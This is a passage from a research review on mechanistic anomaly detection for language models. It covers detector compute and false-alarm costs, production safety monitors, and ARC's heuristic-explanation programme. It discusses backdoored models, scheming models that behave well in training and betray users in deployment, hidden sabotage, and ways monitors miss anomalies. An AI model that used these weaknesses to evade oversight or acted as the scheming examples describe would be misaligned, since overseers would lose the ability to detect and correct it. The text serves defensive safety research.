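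Outsiders could learn a lot from open-weight models, some of which have far more than 8 billion parameters. A clear trend in those models would still leave some doubt about closed ones, whose developers may use different designs and training methods. Those developers have the activations, earlier versions of each model for comparison, and records of real use from which to build a trusted set. Bai and colleagues' experiment shows that a company can run such a test on its own models and publish the results. Outsiders could check those results only if the company let them run detectors on its systems, which it could do without handing over the weights.

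## What would it cost to check every output of a frontier model?

Reading activations takes so little computation that a developer could check every output. A Mahalanobis score for one layer of a large model adds about 0.1% to the computation needed to run it, and a score for every layer adds about 8%. Functional attribution needs hundreds or thousands of passes through the model for each output, so a developer could use it on only a small selection of outputs. False alarms limit checking more than computation does. At a billion outputs a day, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 could raise a million false alarms a day while catching fewer than half of the anomalies.

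### The computing that each detector adds

A transformer of width $d$ represents each token as a list of $d$ numbers. Each layer has about $4d^2$ parameters for attention and $8d^2$ for the feed-forward block. Every parameter costs one multiplication and one addition per token, so a pass through all $L$ layers takes about

$$2\times 12d^2\times L=24Ld^2$$

operations. This leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the conversation, so the percentages below are slightly too high for long conversations.

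To calculate a Mahalanobis distance, the detector multiplies a list of $d$ numbers by a $d\times d$ matrix, which takes about $2d^2$ operations. Scoring every token at every layer therefore adds

$$\frac{2Ld^2}{24Ld^2}=\frac{1}{12}$$

or about 8%. Both $d$ and $L$ cancel, so the share is the same for a small model and a very large one. Scoring a single layer adds $1/(12L)$, which is about 0.1% for a model with 80 layers. The activation detectors that Keenan and colleagues ran on Gemma 2 2B read 8 of its 26 layers, which would add about 2.6% if they scored every token.

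Because the matrix is symmetric, factoring it into a triangular matrix with half as many entries halves the work. Johnston and colleagues also tried measuring distance only along the directions in which the trusted examples vary most. Using 500 of the 8,192 directions takes about 6% of the work, but it ignores the directions in which trusted examples hardly vary, where the full score is most sensitive.

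A sparse autoencoder takes more computation. If its dictionary has $k$ times as many features as the layer has dimensions $d$, the encoder takes $2kd^2$ operations per token. In a model with $L$ layers, this adds about $k/(12L)$ of the model's own computation for each layer it reads, or about 3% with $k=32$ and $L=80$. Counting unfamiliar features adds almost nothing. Reading all 80 layers would take 2.7 times as much computation as the model itself, so a developer would have to choose a few. The share per layer is larger in smaller models, because they have fewer layers. On Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, a dictionary with 131,072 features adds about 8% per layer.

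In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. If a token uses $N_a$ parameters in total, scoring every layer adds a fraction $Ld^2/N_a$ to the computation, however many experts the token skips. Suppose the chosen experts have $2d^2$ parameters between them, instead of the $8d^2$ in a dense layer. Each layer then uses $6d^2$ parameters per token, and the added fraction doubles from one twelfth to one sixth. If the chosen experts have $20d^2$ parameters, it falls to one twenty-fourth.

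### Memory, storage and gradients

The detector also has to keep its matrices in memory. A dense model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 has about 64 billion parameters, which take up 129 GB at two bytes each. One Mahalanobis matrix per layer adds 5.4 billion numbers, or about 11 GB, which is again one twelfth of the model's total. The detector may have to store these numbers more precisely than the model's parameters, which would double or quadruple that share. In a mixture-of-experts model the share is usually smaller, because the model must keep all its experts in memory, including those not used for a given token.

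Memory is a bigger problem for the local outlier factor, which compares each case with its nearest neighbours in the trusted set. For a million trusted examples at this width, the detector must store 16 GB for every layer it reads. Comparing one token with all of them at one layer takes about 16 billion operations, or 13% of a pass through the model. Doing this at all 80 layers would take ten times as much computation as running the model. An approximate neighbour search or scoring only one token per output would reduce the computation.

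Offline detection requires storing activations, because the detector needs the whole batch before it can score anything. In the same model, the activations of one token at all layers take up 1.3 MB. If outputs average 500 tokens and the model produces a billion of them a day, a complete record would need about 650 petabytes (650 million GB) daily. Keeping one layer's activations for only the last token of each output would take 16 terabytes a day, which is manageable for a large company. But the developer would have to choose the layer and token in advance, without knowing what the anomaly looks like.

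Attribution patching needs gradients, which the model does not calculate when it answers a question. Calculating them requires a backward pass through the network, from output to input, which takes about as much computing as the forward pass. The backward pass also needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, which a system serving users normally discards. A developer would then have to repeat the forward pass before running the backward one, which adds about 200% to the computing used for the original forward pass.

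Even this assumes one backward pass per output, which is enough when the answer is a single "Yes" or "No". A long answer has no single score to measure effects on. One could use the probability of the whole answer, but that could miss an anomaly that affects only a few words. One could also run a separate backward pass for each token, but that would take hundreds of passes. Since attribution did not outperform plain activations on average, there is little reason so far to compute it for every output.

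### How long functional attribution takes

Functional attribution requires another forward pass per output for each draw, a slightly altered copy of the model. Keenan and colleagues used 1,000 draws for language models and timed the detector on one H100, a graphics processor (GPU) common in AI data centres.

| Model | Method | Time per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Activation detectors | about 0.1 seconds |
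| Gemma 2 2B | Functional attribution, 1,000 draws | 12 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Functional attribution, 1,000 draws | 26 seconds |

On Gemma, functional attribution took about 120 times as long as the activation detectors, although it needs 1,000 times as many forward passes, probably because its program used the GPU more efficiently. It took 12 seconds per sample for 1,000 draws, or 12 milliseconds per pass, while an activation detector took 0.1 seconds for its single pass. If both methods were well optimised, the ratio would be closer to 1,000.

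The time per sample also depends on the size of the batch. The Llama run took 6 hours and 45 minutes for 939 samples, of which 313 were trusted examples. That is an average of 26 seconds per sample, or 39 seconds per test case if the total is divided among only the 626 test cases. If a developer checked a much larger batch against the same trusted examples, the time spent on those examples would add less to each test case, so 26 seconds is a reasonable estimate for an 8-billion-parameter model and may be slightly too high.

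Keenan and colleagues suggest that about 250 draws would be enough, which would cut the time to roughly 3 seconds on Gemma and 6.5 on Llama. They tested this on an image classifier with a single type of backdoor. The results were unstable below 100 draws and stable above 250, and all versions of the detector had an AUROC above 0.95 by 500. Nobody has published the same test on a language model. The test is also lenient for a detector that must run at a very low false-positive rate. Using fewer draws adds random error to each correlation, so a few normal outputs can get the most suspicious scores by chance without lowering the AUROC much.

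Waiting time is another obstacle, because the detector works through the altered copies one after another and cannot score any output until it has finished the last one. In the Llama experiment, that took nearly seven hours. A developer could save the copies and run them on many GPUs at once, but 1,000 copies of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 16 terabytes. Functional attribution is therefore better suited to investigating outputs afterwards than to stopping them before they reach the user.

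Checking every output this way is far too expensive at present prices. Checking a billion outputs a day at 26 seconds each would keep about 300,000 H100s busy around the clock, for a model with only 8 billion parameters.

### Few false alarms, few catches

To see what a given AUROC implies at a strict threshold, assume that normal and anomalous scores both follow bell curves with the same spread, and that the average anomaly lies $\delta$ spreads above the average normal case. Then

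$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad \text{share caught}=\Phi(\delta-z)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$, and $z$ is the threshold, measured in standard deviations above the mean for non-anomalous cases. For a false-positive rate of 0.1%, $z$ is 3.09.

An AUROC of 0.98 corresponds to $\delta=2.90$. The average anomaly then scores just below the threshold, so the detector catches 43% of anomalies. An AUROC of 0.74, the average for Mahalanobis distance on the quirky Llama models, corresponds to $\delta=0.91$. The average anomaly then scores more than two spreads below the threshold, so the detector catches 1.5% of anomalies.

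The table shows the share of anomalies caught at four false-positive rates. The last row shows the number of daily false alarms for a model that produces a billion outputs a day.

| AUROC | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | One in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 (Mahalanobis distance, Llama average) | 8% | 1.5% | 0.25% | 0.006% |
| 0.936 (quantum entropy, Mistral average) | 43% | 17% | 6% | 0.5% |
| 0.98 (functional attribution, contextual backdoor) | 72% | 43% | 21% | 3% |
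| 0.999 (functional attribution, simple trigger on Gemma) | 98% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| False alarms a day | 10 million | 1 million | 100,000 | 1,000 |

Suppose 100 of the billion outputs are truly anomalous. At an AUROC of 0.98 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector flags a million outputs, about 43 of which are real anomalies. Reviewers would have to check roughly 23,000 flagged outputs for each real anomaly they found. Checking all million at a minute each would take about 2,100 eight-hour shifts every day. If the company can review only 1,000 outputs a day, it has to raise the threshold so high that the detector catches only 3 of the 100 anomalies.

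These figures assume that scores follow bell curves, and a real detector could perform better or worse. If most anomalies scored above every normal case, it could catch far more of them at the same AUROC. But activations often have more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, and harmless outputs of an unfamiliar kind may score as high as real anomalies. A threshold meant to flag 0.1% of normal outputs would then flag more, and raising it would cause the detector to miss more anomalies.

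Published tests are too small to establish a very low false-positive rate. Keenan and colleagues' language-model results come from 313 normal cases, so even if a detector flags none of them, its true false-positive rate could still be around 1%. Showing with reasonable confidence that the rate is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 normal cases without a false alarm, and showing that it is below one in a million requires about 3 million. At 26 seconds each, 3 million cases would take more than 21,000 GPU-hours.

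Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold to allow a fixed false-positive rate on the trusted set, such as 5%, or adjusting it as new scores come in. At a billion outputs a day, a 5% rate would produce 50 million false alarms a day. An adjustable threshold can keep the number of alarms steady when normal use changes, but if people begin to trigger a backdoor often, the threshold could also adjust until those outputs no longer raise alarms.

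Labelled examples don't guarantee a low rate of false alarms either. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) tests supervised probes for mistakes in a model's calls to external tools. To catch 90% of the errors, the probes flagged on average about 34% of normal cases on 70-billion-parameter models and 50–60% on models with about 8 billion. The lower rate on larger models is encouraging, but a third of normal traffic is still far too much to review. Tool-calling errors may also be harder to detect than a backdoor, since a model can make them while working normally.

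Long outputs make false alarms more common. If a detector scores every token, flags the output when any token passes the threshold, and wrongly flags 0.1% of tokens, then a 500-token output has a 39% chance of a false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. Keeping the rate for the whole output at 0.1% would require a rate of about two in a million per token. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so the real effect is smaller, but it can still be serious. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes for cyberattack requests at Google DeepMind. One probe, which used the highest value of a moving average, flagged 1% of short harmless prompts and 13.6% of harmless prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens. A better design flagged 0.7% of the short prompts and 1.2% of the long ones, so an anomaly detector may be able to avoid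 most of the problem too.

### Checking in two stages

Keenan and colleagues suggest a two-stage system in which an activation detector with a low threshold screens everything and functional attribution checks what the detector flags.

If the activation detector flags a million outputs a day, checking them with 1,000 draws each, at 26 seconds per output, would take about 7,200 GPU-hours, or 300 H100s running all day. With 250 draws, it would take about 1,800 GPU-hours. Both figures are for a model with 8 billion parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with 80 billion active parameters would need 72,000 GPU-hours a day at 1,000 draws. The time may grow more slowly than that, because Llama took only about twice as long as Gemma despite having around four times as many parameters.

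A ratio is more useful for a developer who already pays to run the large model. If the first stage passes on a share $r$ of all outputs, and the second stage uses $T$ draws, the second stage adds about

$$r\times T$$

forward passes for every output the model produces. With $r=0.1\%$ and $T=1{,}000$, this comes to one extra pass per output, whatever the size of the model. That is about what it would cost to have an equally large model read all the traffic, which Kramár and colleagues describe as potentially doubling the cost. In GPU time the increase could be smaller, because a GPU can process the tokens of a finished text together but has to generate new ones in sequence.

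The benefit is a much shorter list for human reviewers. Suppose each stage has an AUROC of 0.98 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and their errors are independent. The first stage passes on a million normal outputs and 43 anomalies, and the second narrows these to about 1,000 normal outputs and 18 anomalies. A single detector with the same AUROC would catch only 3 anomalies if limited to 1,000 false alarms. Assuming independence is optimistic, because the first stage passes on the strangest normal outputs and the second stage may be more likely to flag them too. Keenan and colleagues argue that their scores should be largely independent of activation-based ones, but leave measuring this to future work.

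A more serious weakness is that functional attribution never examines the anomalies that the first stage misses. Lowering the first stage's threshold would send on more anomalies, but also more normal outputs. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a first stage with an AUROC of 0.98 must send on 5% of normal outputs to include 90% of the anomalies, and one with an AUROC of 0.74 must send on 65%. With 1,000 draws, functional attribution would then add an average of about 50 forward passes per output in the first case and 650 in the second.

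The contextual backdoor in Gemma is even harder to screen for, because Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.554 on it. To catch 90% of the anomalies, a Mahalanobis screen would have to send 86% of normal outputs on to functional attribution, so it would save almost no compute. TED, the best activation detector on that backdoor, would do only somewhat better. A two-stage system therefore works best where the activation detector is already good and functional attribution adds least.

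### What companies spend on monitoring

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published the costs of running monitors that read a frontier model's activations. An anomaly detector could read the same activations in the same way, so these costs are more informative than the monitors' error rates. The error rates don't carry over to a detector that has only a trusted set, because the monitors use supervised probes to find known kinds of misuse.

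*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe monitors every conversation as the model writes. It sends suspicious ones to a classifier built from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores. For a month from December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without acting on the results. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

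Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its system would add roughly 1% to computing if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The first generation, which did not use probes, added 23.7% and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues thought these increases made it less practical to deploy. Computing a Mahalanobis score at every layer would add 8%, which is between the figures for the two generations. A developer who limited the increase to 1% could score about 10 of 80 layers.

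Most of the compute saving came from the first stage. In an intermediate version, a small language model screened all conversations and passed about 10% to a classifier three times its size. The small model accounted for 77% of the total compute because it read every conversation. Replacing it with a probe, along with the other changes, cut compute by another factor of eight. For a model with 46 layers and a width of 4,096, a probe that reads every layer takes about 377,000 operations per token, against 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. A Mahalanobis score at every layer would take about 1.5 billion, which is 4,096 times as many as the probe but a fifth as many as the separate classifier.

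However, Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe missed the fewest attacks when it read every layer, and did worse as they removed layers. They also found that the probe and the external classifier tended to make different mistakes, and that averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. This supports combining two kinds of detector in general, but it doesn't show that functional attribution and activation detectors would complement each other equally well.

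At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues compared probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with language models prompted to detect cyberattack requests. The probes were over 10,000 times cheaper. A combined system that used Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe's score was inconclusive cost about one fiftieth as much as Flash alone and had a slightly lower overall error, although the margins of error were wide. The table compares the main probe with Flash on some of the test sets.

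| Test set | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short harmless prompts, wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions, wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks, missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks disguised in a story, missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Both monitors made far more false alarms on harmless questions that resembled attacks than on other harmless prompts, so a single false-alarm rate can be misleading. Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they chose the thresholds, because real attacks are very rare. Even so, a false-alarm rate of 0.7% on a billion harmless prompts a day would produce 7 million false alarms daily.

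Rates can also change between a test set and real use. Cunningham and colleagues set two earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats, but the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. The lower rates favoured the developer, but they show that even classifiers trained on labelled examples can be off by a factor of two or three. An anomaly detector with a small and unusually clean trusted set could be off by much more, and its rate would probably be higher in real use than in testing.

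The false-positive rate a developer can tolerate depends on what happens after an alarm. At a billion outputs a day, Anthropic's rate of 0.05% would mean 500,000 refusals, far too many for people to review, but refusals are automatic and annoy the user only briefly. An anomaly detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would refuse twice as often, still less than the 0.38% of Anthropic's first generation. If the developer withheld flagged answers without investigating them, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 could therefore stop 43% of anomalies at this rate, which a company might accept. This would block some attacks, but the developer would not learn that the model had a backdoor, because it could not distinguish the real cases from the false alarms.

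The low-compute second stage in these systems is also hard to copy for mechanistic anomaly detection. A small language model can read a conversation and confirm that it is about building a weapon. But a mechanistic anomaly may produce text that looks normal, and then the second stage has to examine the large model itself. If it does this by functional attribution with 1,000 draws, a 1% compute budget covers one output in 100,000. At that threshold, a first stage with an AUROC of 0.98 would send 9% of the anomalies to the second stage, and one with an AUROC of 0.74 would send 0.04%.

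## What has the theory-first programme proposed, and how far has it got?

The detectors built so far replace Christiano's idea of an explanation with a statistic, such as a distance or a correlation. Since 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tried to define such an explanation and find a way to produce one for a real network. It has not published a detector for language models. Its best methods work on networks with random weights, and the largest trained network that its researchers more or less understand has 32 parameters. By 2026 they had mostly set anomaly detection aside to work on the explanations it would need.

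### A method with no known way to fail

ARC wants a method that keeps working however capable the model becomes. It explains on its website that its researchers are unsatisfied with an algorithm if they can think of any plausible way it would eventually break down. By this standard, a detector that caught every existing backdoor would still be inadequate if someone could describe a future model that would evade it. The researchers can therefore discard most ideas without building anything. They acknowledge that they may also miss methods that work because real networks happen to have a convenient structure.

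In 2022 the Alignment Research Center divided the work into three problems: defining what counts as an explanation, using explanations to tell normal cases from abnormal ones, and finding explanations for real networks. Christiano thought the last might well be impossible. In the comments on the center's post, he added that if the approach failed, it would most likely be because nobody could define an explanation or because nobody could find one for the behaviour that matters.

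### What a heuristic explanation is

Proving that a large network behaves well is infeasible, so ARC uses arguments that can turn out to be wrong. These arguments rest on the presumption of independence, which means treating two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If nothing in the network connects them, the probability of catastrophe is about $10^{-18}$. Estimating this probability by running random inputs would take about $10^{18}$ runs, while measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million. However, the second method presumes that the conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

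Covariance propagation applies the same idea to a network, layer by layer. It treats the values in each layer as if they followed normal distributions (bell curves), and tracks their averages and how they vary together. In a small example network, the input $x$ follows a standard normal distribution, two neurons compute $a=\max(x,0)$ and $b=\max(-x,0)$, and a third computes $y=\max(a+b,0)$. The goal is to find the average of $y$.

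Both $a$ and $b$ have an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, so their sum averages 0.798. For a bell curve with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average after the cut-off at zero is

$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma)+\sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point and $\varphi$ is its height there. The answer therefore depends on how much $a+b$ varies.

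| Method | Variance of $a+b$ | Average of $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Treat $a$ and $b$ as independent | 0.682 | 0.871 |
| Include their covariance, −0.159 | 0.363 | 0.824 |
| Exact answer | 0.363 | 0.798 |

The first estimate is too high because $a$ and $b$ come from the same input, and one is always zero when the other is positive. Including the covariance corrects for this. The remaining error comes from using a bell curve, which allows negative values of $a+b$ that never occur. Cumulant propagation reduces such errors by also tracking higher-order cumulants, which describe things like lopsidedness and how three or more numbers vary together. None of these estimates requires running the network on any input.

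### From an explanation to a detector

Christiano's test leaves out a small part of the explanation and checks whether the rest still accounts for the new output, so the test depends on what counts as a part. Christiano wanted the parts to resemble terms in a sum. If any selection of cases could count as a part, the test would be useless, because one could always choose a selection to suit the new case.

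The approach also assumes that an efficient algorithm can tell mechanisms apart. Christiano illustrated this with a test for prime numbers, which checks whether $x^n$ and $x$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$. Every prime passes for every $x$, but so do rare composite numbers such as 561, for a different reason. A small change to the test separates the two groups. Christiano knew of no case in which two clearly distinct mechanisms produce the same result and no efficient algorithm can distinguish them. He asked for counterexamples and admitted that he could not formally explain why none should exist.

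Even if such an algorithm always exists, a defender may be unable to find it. ARC studied this problem in a 2024 paper on backdoor defence, which it motivates by an analogy with deceptive alignment. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues proved that a defender can efficiently protect any class of functions that is efficiently learnable from examples. For small decision trees, defending is easier than learning. But strong obfuscation could hide a mechanism from anyone who sees only the finished weights.

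In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Mike Winer, who stresses that he speaks only for himself, explains how ARC hopes to get around this. The method would involve monitoring the whole training process and recording each new structure as it appears in the weights. A developer that trains its own model could do this, but someone who downloads a finished model would not have the record.

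### Two easier targets

ARC has often worked on simpler problems with a clear definition of failure. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, describes one called safe distillation, in which a developer trains a fast model to give the same answers as a trusted model that reasons slowly. The fast model might behave well only until it recognises that it is in deployment. The detector must flag any answer that differs from the one the slow model would have given, without taking longer than the fast model.

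In safe distillation, the slow model defines what is normal, so the detector doesn't have to decide whether an unfamiliar reason is a bad one. Matolcsi reports that ARC expected to need a solution to safe distillation before it could solve the general problem. He doubts that the slow model helps much in practice. In his example, the fast model is a strong chess network and the slow one searches every possible continuation to the end of the game. They often choose the same move, but he cannot imagine matching the network's activations to steps in the search. The same difficulty arises if the slow model reasons at length in words, searches the web or consults people, while the fast model answers immediately.

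The other target is the probability of a very rare output. With a slow but reliable checker for catastrophic outputs, a developer could train the model to produce them less often, but would first need to estimate their probability. Random sampling can't provide that estimate if catastrophic outputs occur only once in a trillion inputs.

In 2024 ARC researchers tried to estimate such probabilities in small language models. One approach fitted a simple distribution to the model's activations and extrapolated from it to outputs too rare to sample. Another, importance sampling, chose inputs likely to cause the rare output, then reweighted the results to correct for that choice. If a type of input normally appears once in a million cases but makes up half of the sample, each hit from it gets a weight of two millionths. Both approaches did better than plain random sampling, and importance sampling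 did best. Jacob Hilton of ARC discusses this work in a talk, *Low probability estimation*.

This result is only partly encouraging for ARC. Importance sampling works well when a search can move towards the dangerous inputs. If a backdoor's trigger is an arbitrary password, the search may have nothing to guide it until it has found the whole password. Extrapolating from activations does not require finding the trigger, but it was less accurate.

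### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal, the matching sampling principle. Suppose one wants the average output of a network $f$ and can afford to run it $N$ times. The average of $N$ random runs has an expected squared error of $\text{Var}(f)/N$. ARC conjectures that, given a suitable explanation of the network, some "mechanistic" method can always do at least as well for a similar amount of computing:

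$$\big(\text{estimate}-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2\le\frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N}$$

This has to hold on average over many related questions about the network, because otherwise the explanation could just contain the answer to one of them.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Suppose a network takes $n$ bits as input, its structure suggests an average output of 0, and it outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs someone has checked. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1, but without an explanation of why the output is always 1, a mechanistic method would estimate $100/2^n$, because it would still assume an average of 0 on the unchecked inputs. The rule is meant for deceptive models, which behave well on every input a tester is likely to try.

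The explanation also has to be affordable to produce. ARC hopes to build it alongside the model during training, using about as much computing as the training itself, which would roughly double the cost. The added cost would be huge for a frontier model, but the developer would pay it only once rather than for every output.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, published in May 2026, reports the main success so far. An MLP is a plain network in which each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and applies a simple function such as the cut-off at zero. The method starts from inputs that follow a bell curve and carries estimated cumulants through the network layer by layer. The number of cumulants grows quickly with their order. A layer of 256 neurons has about 65,000 entries for pairs and 17 million for triples, so the method can track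 higher orders only with a lot of compute.

For a fixed number of layers, the computation that mechanistic estimation needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the network's width, while for sampling it grows with the square of the width. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the best versions beat sampling on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the computation. They could also estimate some probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could detect, with an error below 30%. However, the methods often took longer than sampling in practice, because nobody had seriously optimised them for real hardware. They also work less well on deep networks.

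The bigger limitation is that these networks are untrained and have random weights. In a wide random network, the activations roughly follow bell curves, so a few low-order cumulants describe them well. Training can create specific high-order patterns that matter a great deal, and the method would need extra information about which of them to track. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, with trained networks as the much harder inductive step.

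ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, that serve as test cases. ARC has spent longest on models that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. It counts a model as fully understood if the explanation relies on no more coincidences than training had to produce, a measure Hilton introduced in 2024 as "surprise accounting". The smallest model for the second-largest-number task has 10 parameters. Its explanation relies on facts about the weights that together amount to about 40 yes-or-no coincidences, which is plausibly how many training had to produce.

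| Network | Parameters | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-largest of 2 numbers | 10 | Trained | Full explanation, far more efficient than sampling |
| Second-largest of 3 numbers | 32 | Trained | More or less understood, roughly matches sampling |
| Second-largest of 10 numbers | 432 | Trained | Partly understood, does not match sampling |
| 4 hidden layers of 256 neurons | about 330,000 | Random | Beats sampling |

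In the 432-parameter model, ARC found some neurons that track the largest number so far, and others that do the same while leaving out one number. These findings were enough to design a better model by hand, but not to estimate the trained model's 95.3% accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. ARC would consider matching sampling's efficiency a major breakthrough. Llama 3.1 8B, on which EleutherAI tested its detectors, has about 250 million times as many parameters as the 32-parameter model.

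A commenter under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano's 2026 post about returning to lead ARC, claims to have calculated the 432-parameter model's accuracy exactly from its weights. The code is private. The reported figure agrees with a random-sampling estimate to six decimal places, but sampling would need tens of billions of runs to be reliably that precise, so the calculation may have used the same samples. If so, it would not meet ARC's challenge.

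ARC is also seeking outside help with random networks through a contest, with a prize pool of at least $100,000, for improving on its estimates. The second phase closes on 17 October 2026 and uses networks 16 layers deep and 1,024 neurons wide, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. Each network has about 17 million weights and is still untrained. The computing budget would cover roughly 65,000 runs of each network.

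### Harmless novelty and habitual scheming

Matolcsi doubts that an explanation of a frontier model, even if ARC could produce one, would separate dangerous cases from harmless ones. In his version of the vault example, a robber attacks with a swarm of nanobots, which never appeared in the trusted set. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's down before the diamond leaves the vault. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any definition of the usual reason for the diamond staying in the vault would include this defence and exclude camera tampering. He expects false alarms even when a robber uses a slightly different drill. His colleagues expected them only in more outlandish cases, but he concedes that the disagreement may be meaningless while nobody has an algorithm to discuss.

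A commenter called Vaniver had raised a similar problem in 2022 with a new cancer drug. Nothing has cured that cancer before, so no trusted example can show the normal way for the drug to work. Christiano replied that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, but that the recovery itself can have a new cause. The detector should therefore check that the patient looks healthy because they are healthy.

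Christiano's post suggested doing this by comparing two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the AI stops a robber in a new way, both sensors give good readings because the diamond is safe, which is also why they agree in the trusted set. If someone tampers with both, each reading has its own cause, and the usual reason for their agreement is missing. The detector would look for an explanation that accounts for each reading on its own but explains as little of their agreement as possible. Whether this would work depended on unsettled details of the explanations, so ARC mostly put the idea on hold.

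Matolcsi's next objection concerns a scheming model, which always does whatever will help it gain power later. It behaves well during training and betrays its users at some point in deployment, in one sense for the same reason. A detector that defined the model's usual reason broadly enough to cover both would miss the betrayal, but a narrower definition would bring back the false alarms.

Christiano answered a version of this objection in the comments on his 2022 post. He argued that if the model always decides to tell the truth in training, an explanation can treat that decision as constant, and the explanation will fail the first time the model lies. Xu later gave Filan a similar answer about the day-50 model.

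This reply works only if the decision never or very rarely changes in training. Matolcsi points out that a scheming model might already have carried out small acts of sabotage that nobody noticed. The fixed answer still explains enough of the training behaviour only if these acts are rarer than the amount of contamination the detector allows for; otherwise, the detector may have to count sabotage as one of the model's normal reasons.

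Matolcsi worries most that nobody knows what the algorithm would look like. Winer agrees, writing in his 2026 overview that he "can't even begin to articulate" how mechanistic anomaly detection would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic that the method is possible.

### Catching tampering by undoing half of it

ARC later proposed a way to separate harmless novelty from tampering, based on the tendency of half-finished tampering to look inconsistent. Suppose a model predicts what the cameras will show if the AI follows a plan. The detector deletes some of the plan's actions and reruns the prediction. If the AI is honestly defending the diamond, the deletions may let a robber take it, but then every camera shows that it is gone. If the AI is altering the cameras one by one, deleting some of those alterations leaves one camera showing the diamond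 and another showing an empty vault.

Matolcsi considers the idea clever but has four doubts. The first is that nobody has worked out how to do it, or why it needs heuristic explanations. If the plan were in English, one could just delete sentences. Even if people couldn't read the plan, he expects that crude deletions or random noise would reveal some tampering, and he supports such experiments. The proposal looked to him like a separate idea that ARC added once it saw that the original one could not handle unfamiliar events.

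Second, the number of possible deletions grows exponentially with the number of actions, and a plan with 30 actions has about a billion subsets. This worries Matolcsi less, since an efficient search could probably find revealing deletions without trying them all.

His other two doubts concern cases where the test would give the wrong answer:

| What the AI does | Cameras after deleting part of the plan | Result |
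|---|---|---|
| Locks the door and sets an alarm | Agree | Correctly accepted |
| Alters each camera itself | Disagree | Correctly flagged |
| Hires people to alter all the cameras | Probably agree | Wrongly accepted |
| Protects each camera from a robber who wants to alter it | May disagree | Wrongly flagged |

For the hired tamperers, ARC might delete parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan, such as the fact that they will alter the second camera. Matolcsi never understood how this would work. An honest defence also depends on facts such as the constancy of gravity, and he doesn't know whether deleting that fact would make the predicted pictures inconsistent. He says he may have misunderstood the proposal and that there could be a better version. ARC acknowledges that the last case in the table is a weakness, and had no solution when Matolcsi wrote.

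In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC replied to Matolcsi's wider critique of its programme. The researcher wrote that ARC now had much clearer answers to most of Matolcsi's questions than in 2025, though Matolcsi might not find them more comforting. Winer notes that much of what ARC now considers central is missing from Matolcsi's account. But neither reply solves the problem of harmless novelty or the cases where the tampering test fails.

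### Whether anomaly detection is still a goal

Winer's overview lists anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan. The main plan is to record structure as a model learns it, use that record to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model until the estimate is low enough. If this worked, the developer would make the model safe before release and have less need to check every output. Winer still thinks a working anomaly detector would cure deceptive alignment, but says the idea is "mostly on the back burner" and that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

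Christiano takes a similar view in *Returning to ARC*. He still believes that explanations would help to define training goals in terms of the causes behind what people observe. ARC has not developed that idea much recently because he expects the main obstacle to be finding explanations at all. He thinks it very likely that good explanations exist for everything a network does, but less than 50% likely that finding them is about as easy as training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the programme is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

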